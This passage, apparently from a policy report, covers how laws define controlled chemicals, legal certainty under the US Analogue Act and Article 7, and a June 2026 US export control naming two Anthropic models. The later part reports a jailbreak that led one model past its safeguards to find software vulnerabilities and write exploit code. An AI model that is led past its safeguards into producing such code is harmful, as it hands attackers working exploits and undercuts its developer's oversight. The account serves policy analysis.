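The program first runs a substructure search, which looks for the core inside each molecule. It treats the molecule as a map of atoms joined by bonds and checks whether the map of the core fits anywhere within it. Searching for the text "CC(=O)O" could miss a match, because ethyl acetate can also be written as CCOC(C)=O, which doesn't contain that text.

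All three molecules contain the core, but so does aspirin, whose acetate part is attached to a benzene ring. The program therefore also checks the variable position. It rejects aspirin because a benzene ring is not an alkyl group, rejects ethyl acetate because its alkyl group has only two carbons, which is too few, and accepts isoamyl acetate.

Cyclohexyl acetate has the right number of carbons for the perfume rule, but the rule does not specify whether "alkyl" includes rings, so computation alone cannot settle whether the molecule is in the class. The sarin entry avoids this problem with the words "incl. cycloalkyl". For the perfume rule, whoever writes the query has to choose. Without rings, the rule covers 31 molecules. Allowing a single ring would add 44 molecules with six-carbon groups, as well as some with smaller groups.

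A program could check this small family against a complete list of its members, but most drug definitions cover too many molecules to list. Certara (2025), which markets a program for checking controlled drugs, worked through one of the five modifications in the American fentanyl rule. It counted 26 options at each of nine positions, far fewer than the law permits, and got 26⁹, or about 5 trillion, combinations. Some British, Belgian and Italian definitions cover 10³⁰ molecules or more, according to Mihala and colleagues. The software tests only the molecule it is given, without listing the family.

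Belgium makes the programmer's work easier by drawing Markush structures in its law. Programmers have to write extra code for definitions that do not fit the notation, such as a limit on the weight of the whole molecule, which depends on every position at once. Even so, a structural rule is well suited to automation because a program can apply it without an experiment once the structure is known, whereas a rule about what an AI model can do requires someone to run the model.

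### How well the programs work

The best published test comes from the drug industry. Around 2012, companies including AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline and Roche began a joint project through the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit group of life science firms, because each was separately paying experts to interpret the same drug laws. Taylor, Bowden and colleagues (2015), in *The Pistoia Alliance Controlled Substance Compliance Service Project*, report that many of the team at first wanted a database of controlled structures. They gave up the idea when they realised how large the families of controlled compounds were. Some families are infinite because the length of a side chain has no limit.

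Two suppliers built programs that apply rules instead. The team tested them on more than 400 structures, deliberately including some that were close to the legal boundary or known to be contentious. Both programs were more than 99% accurate, so each gave at most about four or five wrong answers. The disagreements were mainly over what the law meant, and in those cases the suppliers had cautiously marked the substance as controlled.

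That figure depends on the team's own decisions about the right answers, and its members found it particularly difficult to agree. Barbiturates, a family of sedatives, were one difficulty. British law covers any barbituric acid with two groups attached at a certain carbon atom. American law refers to derivatives of barbituric acid, and the team could not tell whether the Drug Enforcement Administration meant the same set or only the compounds on its official lists. One test compound was controlled in Britain, possibly controlled in the United States and not controlled in Switzerland. The test shows that software can apply an agreed reading of the law very accurately, and that experts do not always agree on how to read it.

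Larger runs show how much the laws differ. Mihala and colleagues, who work for the company behind one of the two programs, took about two days to check a commercial catalogue of 45.8 million molecules against the laws of 18 countries. They found that 686,815 molecules, or 1.5%, were controlled in at least one country, and seven in ten of those were controlled in only one. Belgium's laws covered 357,368 of the molecules, while India's covered 5,358.

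Much of the difference between countries comes from generic definitions. Certara searched 2.3 million molecules for relatives of fentanyl. Denmark, France, Canada and Germany each controlled between 25 and 30 of them, close to the 25 under international control. Italy, Britain, the United States, Switzerland and Singapore controlled between 169 and 1,108. A company moving samples between laboratories could therefore break the law by sending them to one country rather than another. These counts do not measure accuracy, because there was no agreed set of right answers to compare them with.

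The same kind of search could help governments estimate how many molecules a draft definition would cover before it becomes law. In the catalogue of 45.8 million molecules, Britain's 2016 cannabinoid definition would have covered 237,968, and the narrower 2019 wording covered 110,450. The search could not replace consultation, because it would not show which molecules were useful or include compounds that companies keep secret.

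### Bringing the method to customs

*Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* (Costanzi, 2020) proposed using the drug-checking software as a starting point for a tool for customs officers. The resulting prototype, the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT), converts a chemical's name or registry number into a structure. It standardises the structure so that different salts and isotopic versions of a chemical count as the same chemical, then takes seconds to search for a match among both the single chemicals and the families on several control lists.

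The weak point is the first step, converting the identifier that the user enters. Costanzi and colleagues tested the software on an isotopically labelled version of a listed precursor. It could not convert the compound's name or registry number, but it succeeded with the SMILES text. They want suppliers to print identifiers like SMILES on safety data sheets, because officers seldom have access to them now.

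The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) describes other problems found in trials in 2022. Users had to look chemicals up in outside databases before the tool could search for them. The tool could not pick out a chemical's name from the other text on a customs form, or check several chemicals at once. The Stimson Center concluded that frontline officers could not use the prototype directly.

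Costanzi has since written a free web application from scratch, called CMF-CW, which American University has released. It checks names and other identifiers against the Chemical Weapons Convention schedules, the Australia Group list and a third list for military goods. Neither the NCCT trials nor the CMF-CW announcement included an accuracy figure to compare with the 99% for the drug programs. Customs screening is also harder, because the tool has to work from whatever the exporter typed, while the companies in the drug test supplied clean structures.

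### Who settles the doubtful cases

In many companies the first decision falls to a few specialists, or even one. A mistake can hold up a shipment or a development programme for weeks, according to the Pistoia Alliance's *The global landscape and regulations continue to evolve. Are you ready?*

A company unsure whether its product is controlled can ask the government. In the United States, it can write to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a "chemical determination" on whether the Chemical Weapons Convention schedules cover the product. Regulators received similar questions from the drug companies' project. Taylor and colleagues report that the Home Office confirmed that Britain controlled parahexyl, a cannabis-like compound, and that the International Narcotics Control Board explained what it meant by "isomers". But they also found that regulators could seem reluctant to give guidance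 on specific points.

An official's answer is not always final. In a criminal case, the court decides what the definition covers and can disagree with the government. The Court of Appeal's ruling on nitrous oxide, for example, undermined the official view of poppers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's scientific advisers can only recommend an interpretation. Each state decides what to declare, and the member states together can settle a dispute over interpretation, as they did when they voted on aerosolised drugs.

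Each answer adds a known member to the class, and over time these names form a working list. The OPCW's handbook of declared chemicals and its larger online database are lists of this kind. If CAS has not assigned a chemical a number, the OPCW creates its own key. The database gained 93 chemicals between the 2022 edition, described in OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022), and NACWC's figures for 2024. The handbook also gained 93 chemicals over that period, all newly declared by states.

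Such a list is often enough for everyday trade, since most shipments contain chemicals that have been shipped before. But the Stimson Center notes that the OPCW's database contains known members of each family, not the family rules. Like an item listing, it therefore misses chemicals made for the first time after its last update. As with the Stockholm Convention's indicative lists, a chemical that isn't listed may still be controlled. An officer who finds no match for an unfamiliar compound still needs a chemist, or a program that can apply the family entries, before letting it through.

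## Legal certainty and the limits of open-ended definitions

A trader who misjudges whether a chemical is in a controlled class may go to prison, while a customs officer who makes the same mistake may delay a shipment. Legal systems therefore limit how uncertain a definition can be when crimes depend on it. Courts may punish people only for acts that a clear law had already made criminal, a principle lawyers often call *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law").

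### The European and American tests

In Europe the principle is in Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and states cannot suspend it even in wartime. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) explains that a criminal law must be accessible and foreseeable. This means that the state must have made the law public, and that people must be able to work out, if necessary from court rulings or with a lawyer's advice, what would make them criminally liable and what the penalty would be.

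According to the guide, a law that defines a category will often have grey areas at the edges, but it is precise enough if it is clear in the large majority of cases. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had been selling products that counted as medicines. The Court thought that, with proper legal advice, he should have seen a real risk of prosecution. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), however, the Court found the resulting offence too unclear to support a conviction. Estonia had inherited the offence from Soviet law, and its courts had developed it in an entirely different economic system, according to the International Law Blog's *Legality in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights* (2014). Such disputes are still common. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 7* page lists two judgments on foreseeability from October 2026 alone.

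Article 7 also stops courts from extending a criminal law by analogy to a defendant's disadvantage. A judge cannot apply a ban on one drug to another merely because the second seems just as dangerous. A parliament can ban "similar" drugs, but people must be able to foresee how the word "similar" will be applied.

Under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, American courts treat a criminal law as void for vagueness if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. A court can strike down the whole law or only its application to the case at hand.

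### The American Analogue Act

Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in 1986 to deal with underground chemists who slightly altered listed drugs. The definition of an analogue has three clauses:

- its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II
- its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to that of such a drug, or greater
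- the person concerned intends it to have such an effect, or represents that it does

If someone intends an analogue for human consumption, federal law treats it as a Schedule I drug.

It was also unclear whether a substance could qualify by meeting only one clause of the definition, because an earlier draft had "and" after the first clause and Congress dropped the word without explanation. Babcock (1992), in *United States v. Forbes*, held that a substance must meet the first clause and at least one of the others. Otherwise, concentrated caffeine might be an analogue because it is a stimulant, and so might powdered sugar passed off as cocaine. The government now accepts Babcock's reading.

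The Act does not define "substantially similar". The American Chemical Society had assured Congress that the phrase was meaningful to scientists, but in *Forbes* the government's own chemists disagreed about how to apply it.

The case concerned AET, which the drug company Upjohn had introduced as an antidepressant in 1960. It left the market after some patients suffered toxic side effects, but anyone could still buy it from two chemical manufacturers. The defendants had allegedly ordered it by post from one of these. Prosecutors argued that AET was an analogue of DMT and DET, two listed hallucinogens. One DEA chemist testified that the structures were similar because all three substances belong to the tryptamine family. Another testified that they were not, because AET has a different type of amine, the nitrogen-containing part of the molecule. The first chemist conceded that reputable scientists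 disagreed even about how to judge similarity.

The same prosecutors' office had declined to charge Damon Forbes over AET in 1990 because of this disagreement, and Forbes had obtained a report explaining the decision. Two years later it charged him for the same conduct. Babcock dismissed the case on both grounds of the vagueness doctrine. The defendants could not have found out in advance whether AET was illegal, and the only changes since 1990 were the prosecutors and the chemist they chose. Babcock distinguished the case from that of a woman who had re-entered a military base with a poorly marked boundary, because she could have looked up where the boundary ran, while nobody could look up whether AET was similar to DMT.

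### What a defendant must know

Babcock also relied on the fact that defendants did not have to know a substance was similar to a listed drug. The Supreme Court changed that in *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw). Stephen McFadden had supplied a Virginia video shop with "bath salts", powders that imitate drugs such as cocaine. Some labels stated that the product contained no listed drugs or analogues of them. The trial judge told the jury it was enough that McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with drug-like effects and intended people to consume it.

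The Supreme Court set a higher standard, requiring prosecutors to prove that the defendant either knew the substance was controlled, even without knowing what it was, or knew the features that make it an analogue, even without having heard of the Act. The Court added that a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness because it narrows the offence and limits prosecutors' discretion.

Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with one part of the reasoning, that knowing a drug's identity is enough for a conviction. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. Many people would not know that it is hydrocodone.

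The second kind of proof raises a further difficulty for analogues, because a seller can know exactly how the atoms in a molecule are arranged without knowing whether a jury will find the arrangement "substantially similar" to another. The knowledge requirement protects a courier who thinks a parcel contains incense, but it gives much less protection to someone who has studied the molecule and reached a different conclusion from the government's expert.

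### XLR-11 and the chemists

The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Galecki* (2023) concerned Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie, who ran a company that sold "spice" containing XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid that the government did not list until 2013. Prosecutors treated it as an analogue of a listed cannabinoid, JWH-018. The two molecules share a core, but XLR-11 has a different group at one end and an extra fluorine atom at the other. A jury convicted both men, and the judge sentenced each to 20 years.

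The Ninth Circuit upheld the drug convictions. It said prosecutors can prove similar structure by showing that the two molecules share a significant core and that the remaining differences do not materially change the substance's relevant characteristics. A government expert had testified that XLR-11 worked at least as well as JWH-018. The court's test is more useful to a seller than the Act's wording alone, since laboratories can measure whether an altered molecule still acts on the same receptors. But the court said there might be other ways to prove similarity, so a molecule that fails this test is not necessarily legal.

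In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the defence lawyers Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) argued that the test nearly removes structure from the definition, because the shared core is so common in medicinal chemistry that almost any drug containing it would qualify if its effects were similar. They also described disagreement among the chemists. The prosecution's own expert accepted that there was no standard scientific definition of "substantially similar" and that reasonable chemists would differ. A former DEA chemist testified that he had told the agency the two structures were not similar, and six university professors took the same view. A group of scientists tried to agree on a method for identifying analogues but gave up. In Texas, a jury acquitted a retailer of the same company's products of every charge under the Analogue Act.

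This is one side's account, and the government replied in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024) that juries often have to choose between experts, and that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt protects defendants in close cases. This helps a defendant at trial, but not someone deciding beforehand whether to sell a product.

Galecki and Ritchie could hardly claim that the law had caught them by surprise. They imported XLR-11 under false labels, kept stock in secret storage units and changed ingredients as the government listed each one. An employee testified that they were "just staying one step ahead of legality". Their conduct helped the courts avoid the harder question of what would happen to a seller who hid nothing and agreed with the professors.

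American appeals courts now consistently reject vagueness challenges to the Act. Prelogar and colleagues list rulings from seven other appeals courts, the latest from 2024. One of them, a 1996 decision (Justia), rejected an argument based on *Forbes*. A few judges have been more doubtful. The Fourth Circuit said that vagueness might deserve consideration in an appropriate case (FindLaw). It quoted Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, who had called the meaning of "substantially similar" an open question. In 2020 the Second Circuit upheld convictions involving six cannabinoids (Justia). It found no merit in the defendants' complaint that the jurors did not have to agree on which of the six was an analogue, so a seller can be convicted under the Act without learning which product was illegal.

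### Precision is not the same as narrowness

It might seem that a definition covering thousands of unnamed chemicals must be less certain than one covering a few relatives of a named drug. But breadth is the number of items a rule covers, while precision is how reliably people can tell which ones they are. Suppose a panel of chemists applies two rules to the same 1,000 unlisted compounds:

| Rule | All agree it is covered | All agree it is not covered | They disagree |
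|---|---|---|---|
| A closed structural formula | 300 | 695 | 5 |
| "Substantially similar" to a named drug | 60 | 800 | 140 |

The formula covers at least 100 more compounds than the similarity rule, even if every doubtful case counts as similar. Yet it leaves only five people in a thousand unsure of their legal position.

The sarin entry in the Chemical Weapons Convention works like the formula, and so does the American class of fentanyl relatives, which the Congressional Research Service describes as finite. Such definitions cover thousands of unnamed chemicals but should usually pass both the European and the American tests, because a person who takes advice can reliably find out whether a chemical is covered. They can still contain an ambiguous word, such as "alkyl", which may or may not include rings, but drafters can correct that without changing the rest of the rule.

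A rule based on similarity is harder to fix, because two molecules can be alike in one respect and different in another. The drafters would have to specify which respects matter and how much difference to allow, which would make the rule a structural definition.

In the example, even the similarity rule is clear for 86% of the compounds, which might satisfy the European standard of clarity in the large majority of cases. But sellers trying to avoid the law look for compounds near its edge, so most of the cases that reach court may come from the doubtful 14%. American courts have some sympathy for the prosecution in such cases. The government's brief cites a 1952 Supreme Court ruling that anyone who deliberately goes close to forbidden conduct takes the risk of crossing the line. That reasoning applies to the spice makers, but not to a researcher who arrives at the same molecule while looking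 for a medicine.

Rules based on purpose can be extremely broad and still give fair notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion can apply to any toxic chemical, but people know whether they intend to poison someone with it. Rules based on effect are often less certain for the people who must obey them, as the British dispute over whether poppers were psychoactive showed.

### From treaty to criminal law

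The Chemical Weapons Convention and the drug conventions both require states to create criminal offences, so states have to turn language that diplomats agreed on into law that a court can use to convict. States can live with some ambiguity in a treaty because they can discuss it at their next meeting or settle it by a vote, but the people who have to obey the resulting criminal laws can do neither.

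A country can copy the treaty's list into its own law, as Britain did with the sarin formula. It then has to change its law each time the list changes, and new items remain legal until it does. Alternatively, it can criminalize trade in "any substance listed in the annex, as amended". New entries then automatically become part of national law, which removes the delay but creates several problems.

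If national law automatically followed the 1961 drug convention, which has no waiting period for new entries, a chemical that a firm could legally ship one day might be illegal the next, before anyone outside the government had seen the notice. A new entry must also be public. When a conviction rests entirely on a treaty, the European Court of Human Rights can check whether the state has incorporated the treaty into its law and officially published it. Publishing only the original treaty would do little to help someone accused under an amendment.

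Automatic adoption also reduces the legislature's control. Its members vote once, and an international body then decides which items the offence covers. A careless reference to "the annex" could include entries that the country's government has rejected under the treaty's opt-out procedure.

Strasbourg Observers' *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (2020) discusses the European Court's guidance on offences that refer to another text. Armenia's Constitutional Court had asked about the prosecution of former president Robert Kocharyan for overthrowing the constitutional order, an offence whose meaning depended on the constitution. The European Court accepted this way of writing laws, as long as the two texts together let people foresee what is criminal. It preferred an explicit reference, with the elements of the offence in the criminal law itself. It also said that the outside text may not widen the offence.

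It is unclear how that last condition applies to a list that changes. Adding a chemical to the annex seems to widen the offence, but the legislature had arguably already fixed the scope as "whatever the annex contains". It is safer for national law to set out the forbidden acts, the required knowledge and the penalties, and to use the annex only to identify the items. The law can refer only to entries that bind the country and have appeared in its official journal, and can start each new offence a fixed number of days after publication.

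Named items and closed families fit this arrangement well because each amendment is a definite text with a date. An open-ended entry is harder because its accepted meaning can change while its wording stays the same. The 2021 decision on aerosolised sedatives, for example, interpreted the Chemical Weapons Convention without amending it. A prosecutor might therefore argue that spraying the sedatives for law enforcement had always been illegal, even during the years when states openly disagreed about it. Under Article 7, a defendant could reply that nobody could have foreseen the outcome of the vote.

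### Ways to reduce the uncertainty

One remedy is an advance ruling, like those that American exporters can request on the chemical weapons schedules. The Analogue Act provides no such rulings, and Felman and colleagues complain that the government does not even publish the substances it regards as analogues. Private advice is a poor replacement, as the case of Galecki and Ritchie shows. They wanted to call as witnesses a lawyer and a chemist who had told them that XLR-11 was legal. Both would have refused to testify for fear of incriminating themselves, and the courts would not make the government grant them immunity.

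An advance ruling gives real protection only if it binds prosecutors until the government withdraws it, and a withdrawal should apply only to later conduct. However, manufacturers could use the system to find variants that fall just outside the class. A company selling synthetic cannabinoids, for example, might submit twenty variants and sell the first one the government cleared. Officials could limit this by requiring applicants to identify themselves and explain the intended use, which is easier for a legitimate laboratory than for a company selling drugs labelled as potpourri.

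Knowledge requirements, such as the one in *McFadden*, protect people who did not realise what they were handling. They could also protect people who deliberately avoid finding out, so American judges can tell juries that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. In *Galecki*, the jury could convict if the defendants had known it was highly probable that XLR-11 was a controlled analogue and had deliberately avoided learning the truth. This rule offers no guidance to someone who tried hard to learn the truth and found that the experts disagreed.

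A third remedy is to attach civil duties to the uncertain part of the definition and keep criminal penalties for something definite. A regulator who thinks that a product falls within a broad class could first order the company to stop selling it. The order would name the product and the company could appeal, but ignoring the order would be a crime. People would then face prison only for disobeying a specific instruction, not for breaking a general rule. Enforcement would be delayed and the first sales would go unpunished, so this remedy suits dangers that build up slowly better than it suits a nerve agent.

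States cannot avoid Article 7 simply by calling a penalty civil. The European Court of Human Rights considers how national law classifies the offence, how severe the penalty could be and, most importantly, the nature of the offence. It has treated breaches of military discipline as non-criminal, but it applied Article 7 when Italy confiscated land from companies that no court had tried.

Publishing examples is the easiest way to reduce uncertainty about what a definition covers. Examples work best with a closed definition. With a similarity rule, they show how officials read the words and make it harder for two prosecutors to treat the same substance differently, as happened to Forbes. The examples should also include items that officials consider outside the class. The congressional report on the Analogue Act did this in a small way when it explained that coffee is a stimulant but is not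 chemically similar to a controlled drug. However, each example settles only its own case, and a new compound may fall between two of them.

### Whether firms can bear more uncertainty

Defenders of broad wording often argue that regulated companies can cope with it because they have lawyers and technical staff, deal regularly with regulators, and can postpone a product while they seek advice. European case law partly supports this. The Court expects people in professional activities to take special care in assessing risks, and it has applied this standard to the supermarket manager in *Cantoni*, to directors of a cigarette distributor, and to a manager whose company sold a food supplement with a prohibited additive.

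The argument is convincing when advice is expensive but reliable. A large company can pay a chemist to compare 10,000 compounds with a structural formula, while a student may not be able to. But money does not help if the advisers have no agreed way to answer the question. According to the defence, a firm that consulted six chemistry professors about XLR-11 would have received the same answer from all of them, and a jury would still have convicted its owners.

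Uncertainty about what a definition covers may also lead cautious companies to abandon products near the boundary, including some that are legal and useful, while less scrupulous competitors sell them. In practice, the rule then restricts more than its wording requires, and the extra burden falls mostly on the firms trying to comply.

Not every regulated business is large, either. McFadden supplied a video shop, and British drug controls caught a PhD student unawares, among others. The rules of an AI treaty might likewise cover both a company training the largest models and a volunteer who modifies one at home. Even when the business is large, a prison sentence falls on a person, perhaps a manager who followed the legal department's advice. The case for making firms bear more uncertainty is therefore much stronger for licence conditions and moderate fines than for prison sentences.

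## Naming individual AI models

If a rule names a product, the company that makes it can be sure the rule covers it. In June 2026 the United States became the first country to restrict AI models by name under its export controls. The controls applied to two models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and lasted 18 days.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI programs called classifiers screened requests and passed most of those about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards on Mythos 5 and let only a small group of organisations that defend important software use it. Anthropic said no model had stronger cybersecurity capabilities than Mythos 5.

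Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to "the Mythos or Fable models", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

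Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, the department's export control bureau, tell one company privately that it needs a licence. BIS had used such letters for chips, including Nvidia's H20. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

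Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited this risk. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person worldwide.

It was also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Users send and receive text but never see the weights, and BIS had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. It finds this argument weak, because the regulations do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. One of Anthropic's customers, a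 firm with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down.

The government then relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100. Fable 5 stayed under control until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement entirely.

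### The government's reasons

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found for Fable 5. The jailbreak made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the day after the letter. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and that the government acted reluctantly. In Sacks's view, the bypass removed what separated a consumer product from something close to a cyberweapon. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

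People close to Anthropic dispute much of this. One told Fox Business that officials had first asked the company, without giving details, to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

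These tests are good evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers nothing new. They do not fully address Sacks's concern about what else might be reachable behind Fable 5's safeguards. None of the other eight models had Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards, so the government had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently even if all nine could perform this task. The two sides disagree most about whether the bypass came close to exposing those abilities. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had fully unlocked them, while Anthropic said the bypass had exposed none of them. The government did not publish its evidence.

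### What naming achieved, and the objections

Naming the models let Commerce act three days after their release, whereas the quickest of the 2026 drug listings took about three years. Commerce didn't have to define a dangerous model, which no government has found easy, or work out how many harmless models a definition would also cover. It could also loosen the control quickly by naming the organisations it trusted.

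The drawback was that nobody outside the government could tell why these two models were on the list. On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had evaluated them all against one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

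Without a criterion, it was also hard to rule out a grudge as the motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that this led some people to suspect that the government was targeting the company. Sacks denied any connection, but a published test that Fable 5 failed and GPT-5.5 passed would have been a much stronger answer.

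Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before Congress in July. He testified that it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications receive (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate before release. The listing therefore put pressure on developers it did not name, although they could not know what would get them listed.

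Removing the two named models from the list did not supply a criterion either, and it depended largely on how Anthropic behaved. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases. In September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), the Commerce Secretary said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked." Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the control. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the withdrawal letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

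Mayer Brown suggests a more general approach, in which BIS would work out which technical parameters make a model worrying and publish them under 0Y521, a holding category in its export control list. Every developer could then see which thresholds concern the government. This would answer the complaint about singling out one firm, but developers could design models to stay just below the thresholds, as Nvidia did with chips. BIS would also have to identify the parameters first, and a letter naming a model could still be useful in the meantime.

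### What the name refers to

Lutnick's letter named the models but did not specify what about them it controlled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities. A control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff but no ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers. The effect of a control on dangerous outputs would have depended on how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic understood the order as a control on any use of the running model, which would affect every foreign user.

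A chemical's name leaves much less room for doubt than a model's, because a laboratory can check a sample against a fixed structure. A model's weights are billions of numbers. A developer can change any of them by any amount, and there is no natural point at which the result becomes another model. If one number changes by a millionth, for example, the file is different but the model will behave in practically the same way.

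A cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file, is the closest thing to a registry number for a model. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. A list of hashes would therefore identify only exact copies.

Treaty drafters could write a named entry in at least three ways, and each covers different things:

| Item | Entry gives the product name | Entry gives the exact weights | Entry gives the weights and "anything derived from them" |
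|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different safeguards and name | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same name, retrained weights | Yes | No | Yes, if training started from the old weights |
| New version trained from scratch | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuned copy with a new name | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Merged model with a new name | No | No | Yes |
| Distilled model with a new name | No | No | Depends on the meaning of "derived" |

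Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had different safeguards, the first case in the table, so Commerce had to name both. Anthropic was also planning a third arrangement, for biologists, that would lift the biology safeguards but keep the hacking safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called this arrangement Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. The name would have mattered between 26 and 30 June, when approved organisations could give their foreign staff access to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5.

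A product can also change while its name stays the same. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with the same underlying model, but the new classifier passed more routine coding requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 customers more often got their answers from a different model.

The June order did not stop all use of Mythos Preview, an older model that Anthropic had released to selected partners in April. Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept their access, Outlook Business reports. Anthropic had told those partners that Mythos 5 would be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. The letter's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could have been read to include Mythos Preview, but another passage, quoted in Harvard Law Review, specifies Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order therefore stopped millions of people from using a heavily safeguarded model while a few companies kept using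 a similar one with fewer restrictions.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It may alter all the weights slightly, or leave them alone and add a small separate file of adjustments. In the second case, a treaty entry for the exact weights would still cover the original file but not the adjustments, which people could trade freely. Fine-tuning can remove a dangerous ability or strengthen it, so a regulator can't tell whether a model is dangerous just from knowing that it is a fine-tuned copy.

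**Merged weights.** If two models have the same layout, a developer can blend them number by number:

merged weight = *s* × weight in the named model + (1 − *s*) × weight in the other model

A developer could blend a named model with another model. If *s* is the named model's share of the blend, the result is the named model at *s* = 1 and the other model at *s* = 0. If a treaty set the threshold at 0.5, developers could avoid it by choosing 0.49. The share is also a poor guide to which abilities survive the blending.

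**Distilled models.** In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. The new model need not share the original's weights or layout, so comparing the two files may not show that one came from the other. A treaty could treat any model trained on a named model's answers as derived from it. But people post AI-written text all over the internet, and most new models are trained on internet text, so a strict version of this rule could cover nearly all of them. A workable version would have to require a minimum quantity of answers or proof that the developer collected them deliberately.

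Fine-tuned and merged copies mattered little in June because Anthropic kept the weights private. They would matter much more for a model whose developer had published its weights, since thousands of people might already have made altered copies under new names. A model can be distilled whether or not its weights are published. If the China-linked group that worried officials had distilled Mythos, the entry would not have covered the resulting model.

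### How quickly a list of names would age

Release dates from 2026 give a rough idea of how quickly a list of named models would go out of date. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates Mythos Preview to April, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to 9 June, and the wider release of three GPT-5.6 models to July, after OpenAI had first given them to government-approved partners. Counting only the developers of these models, a list of every model whose use the developer or the US government had specially restricted would have needed one name in April, three by mid-June and six by July, so a list completed in April and not updated would have covered one of the six by July.

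The number of unlisted successors depends on how long a listing takes and how often developers release new models. Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview by about two months. That is a single interval and may be unusually short, so the table also shows the result for a six-month interval.

| Route to a listing | Time taken | Successors by then, one every two months | Successors by then, one every six months |
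|---|---|---|---|
| The letter of June 2026 | 3 days after release | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention annex, if nobody objects | At least 9 months | 4 | 1 |
| The joint novichok proposal | 20 months | 10 | 3 |
| The fastest of the 2026 drug listings | About 3 years | 18 | 6 |

Even at the slower pace, the most favourable treaty procedure would list a model only after its replacement was on sale. The older model might still be harmful, and people could go on using it for years if its weights were public, but developers and most customers would have moved on to newer models.

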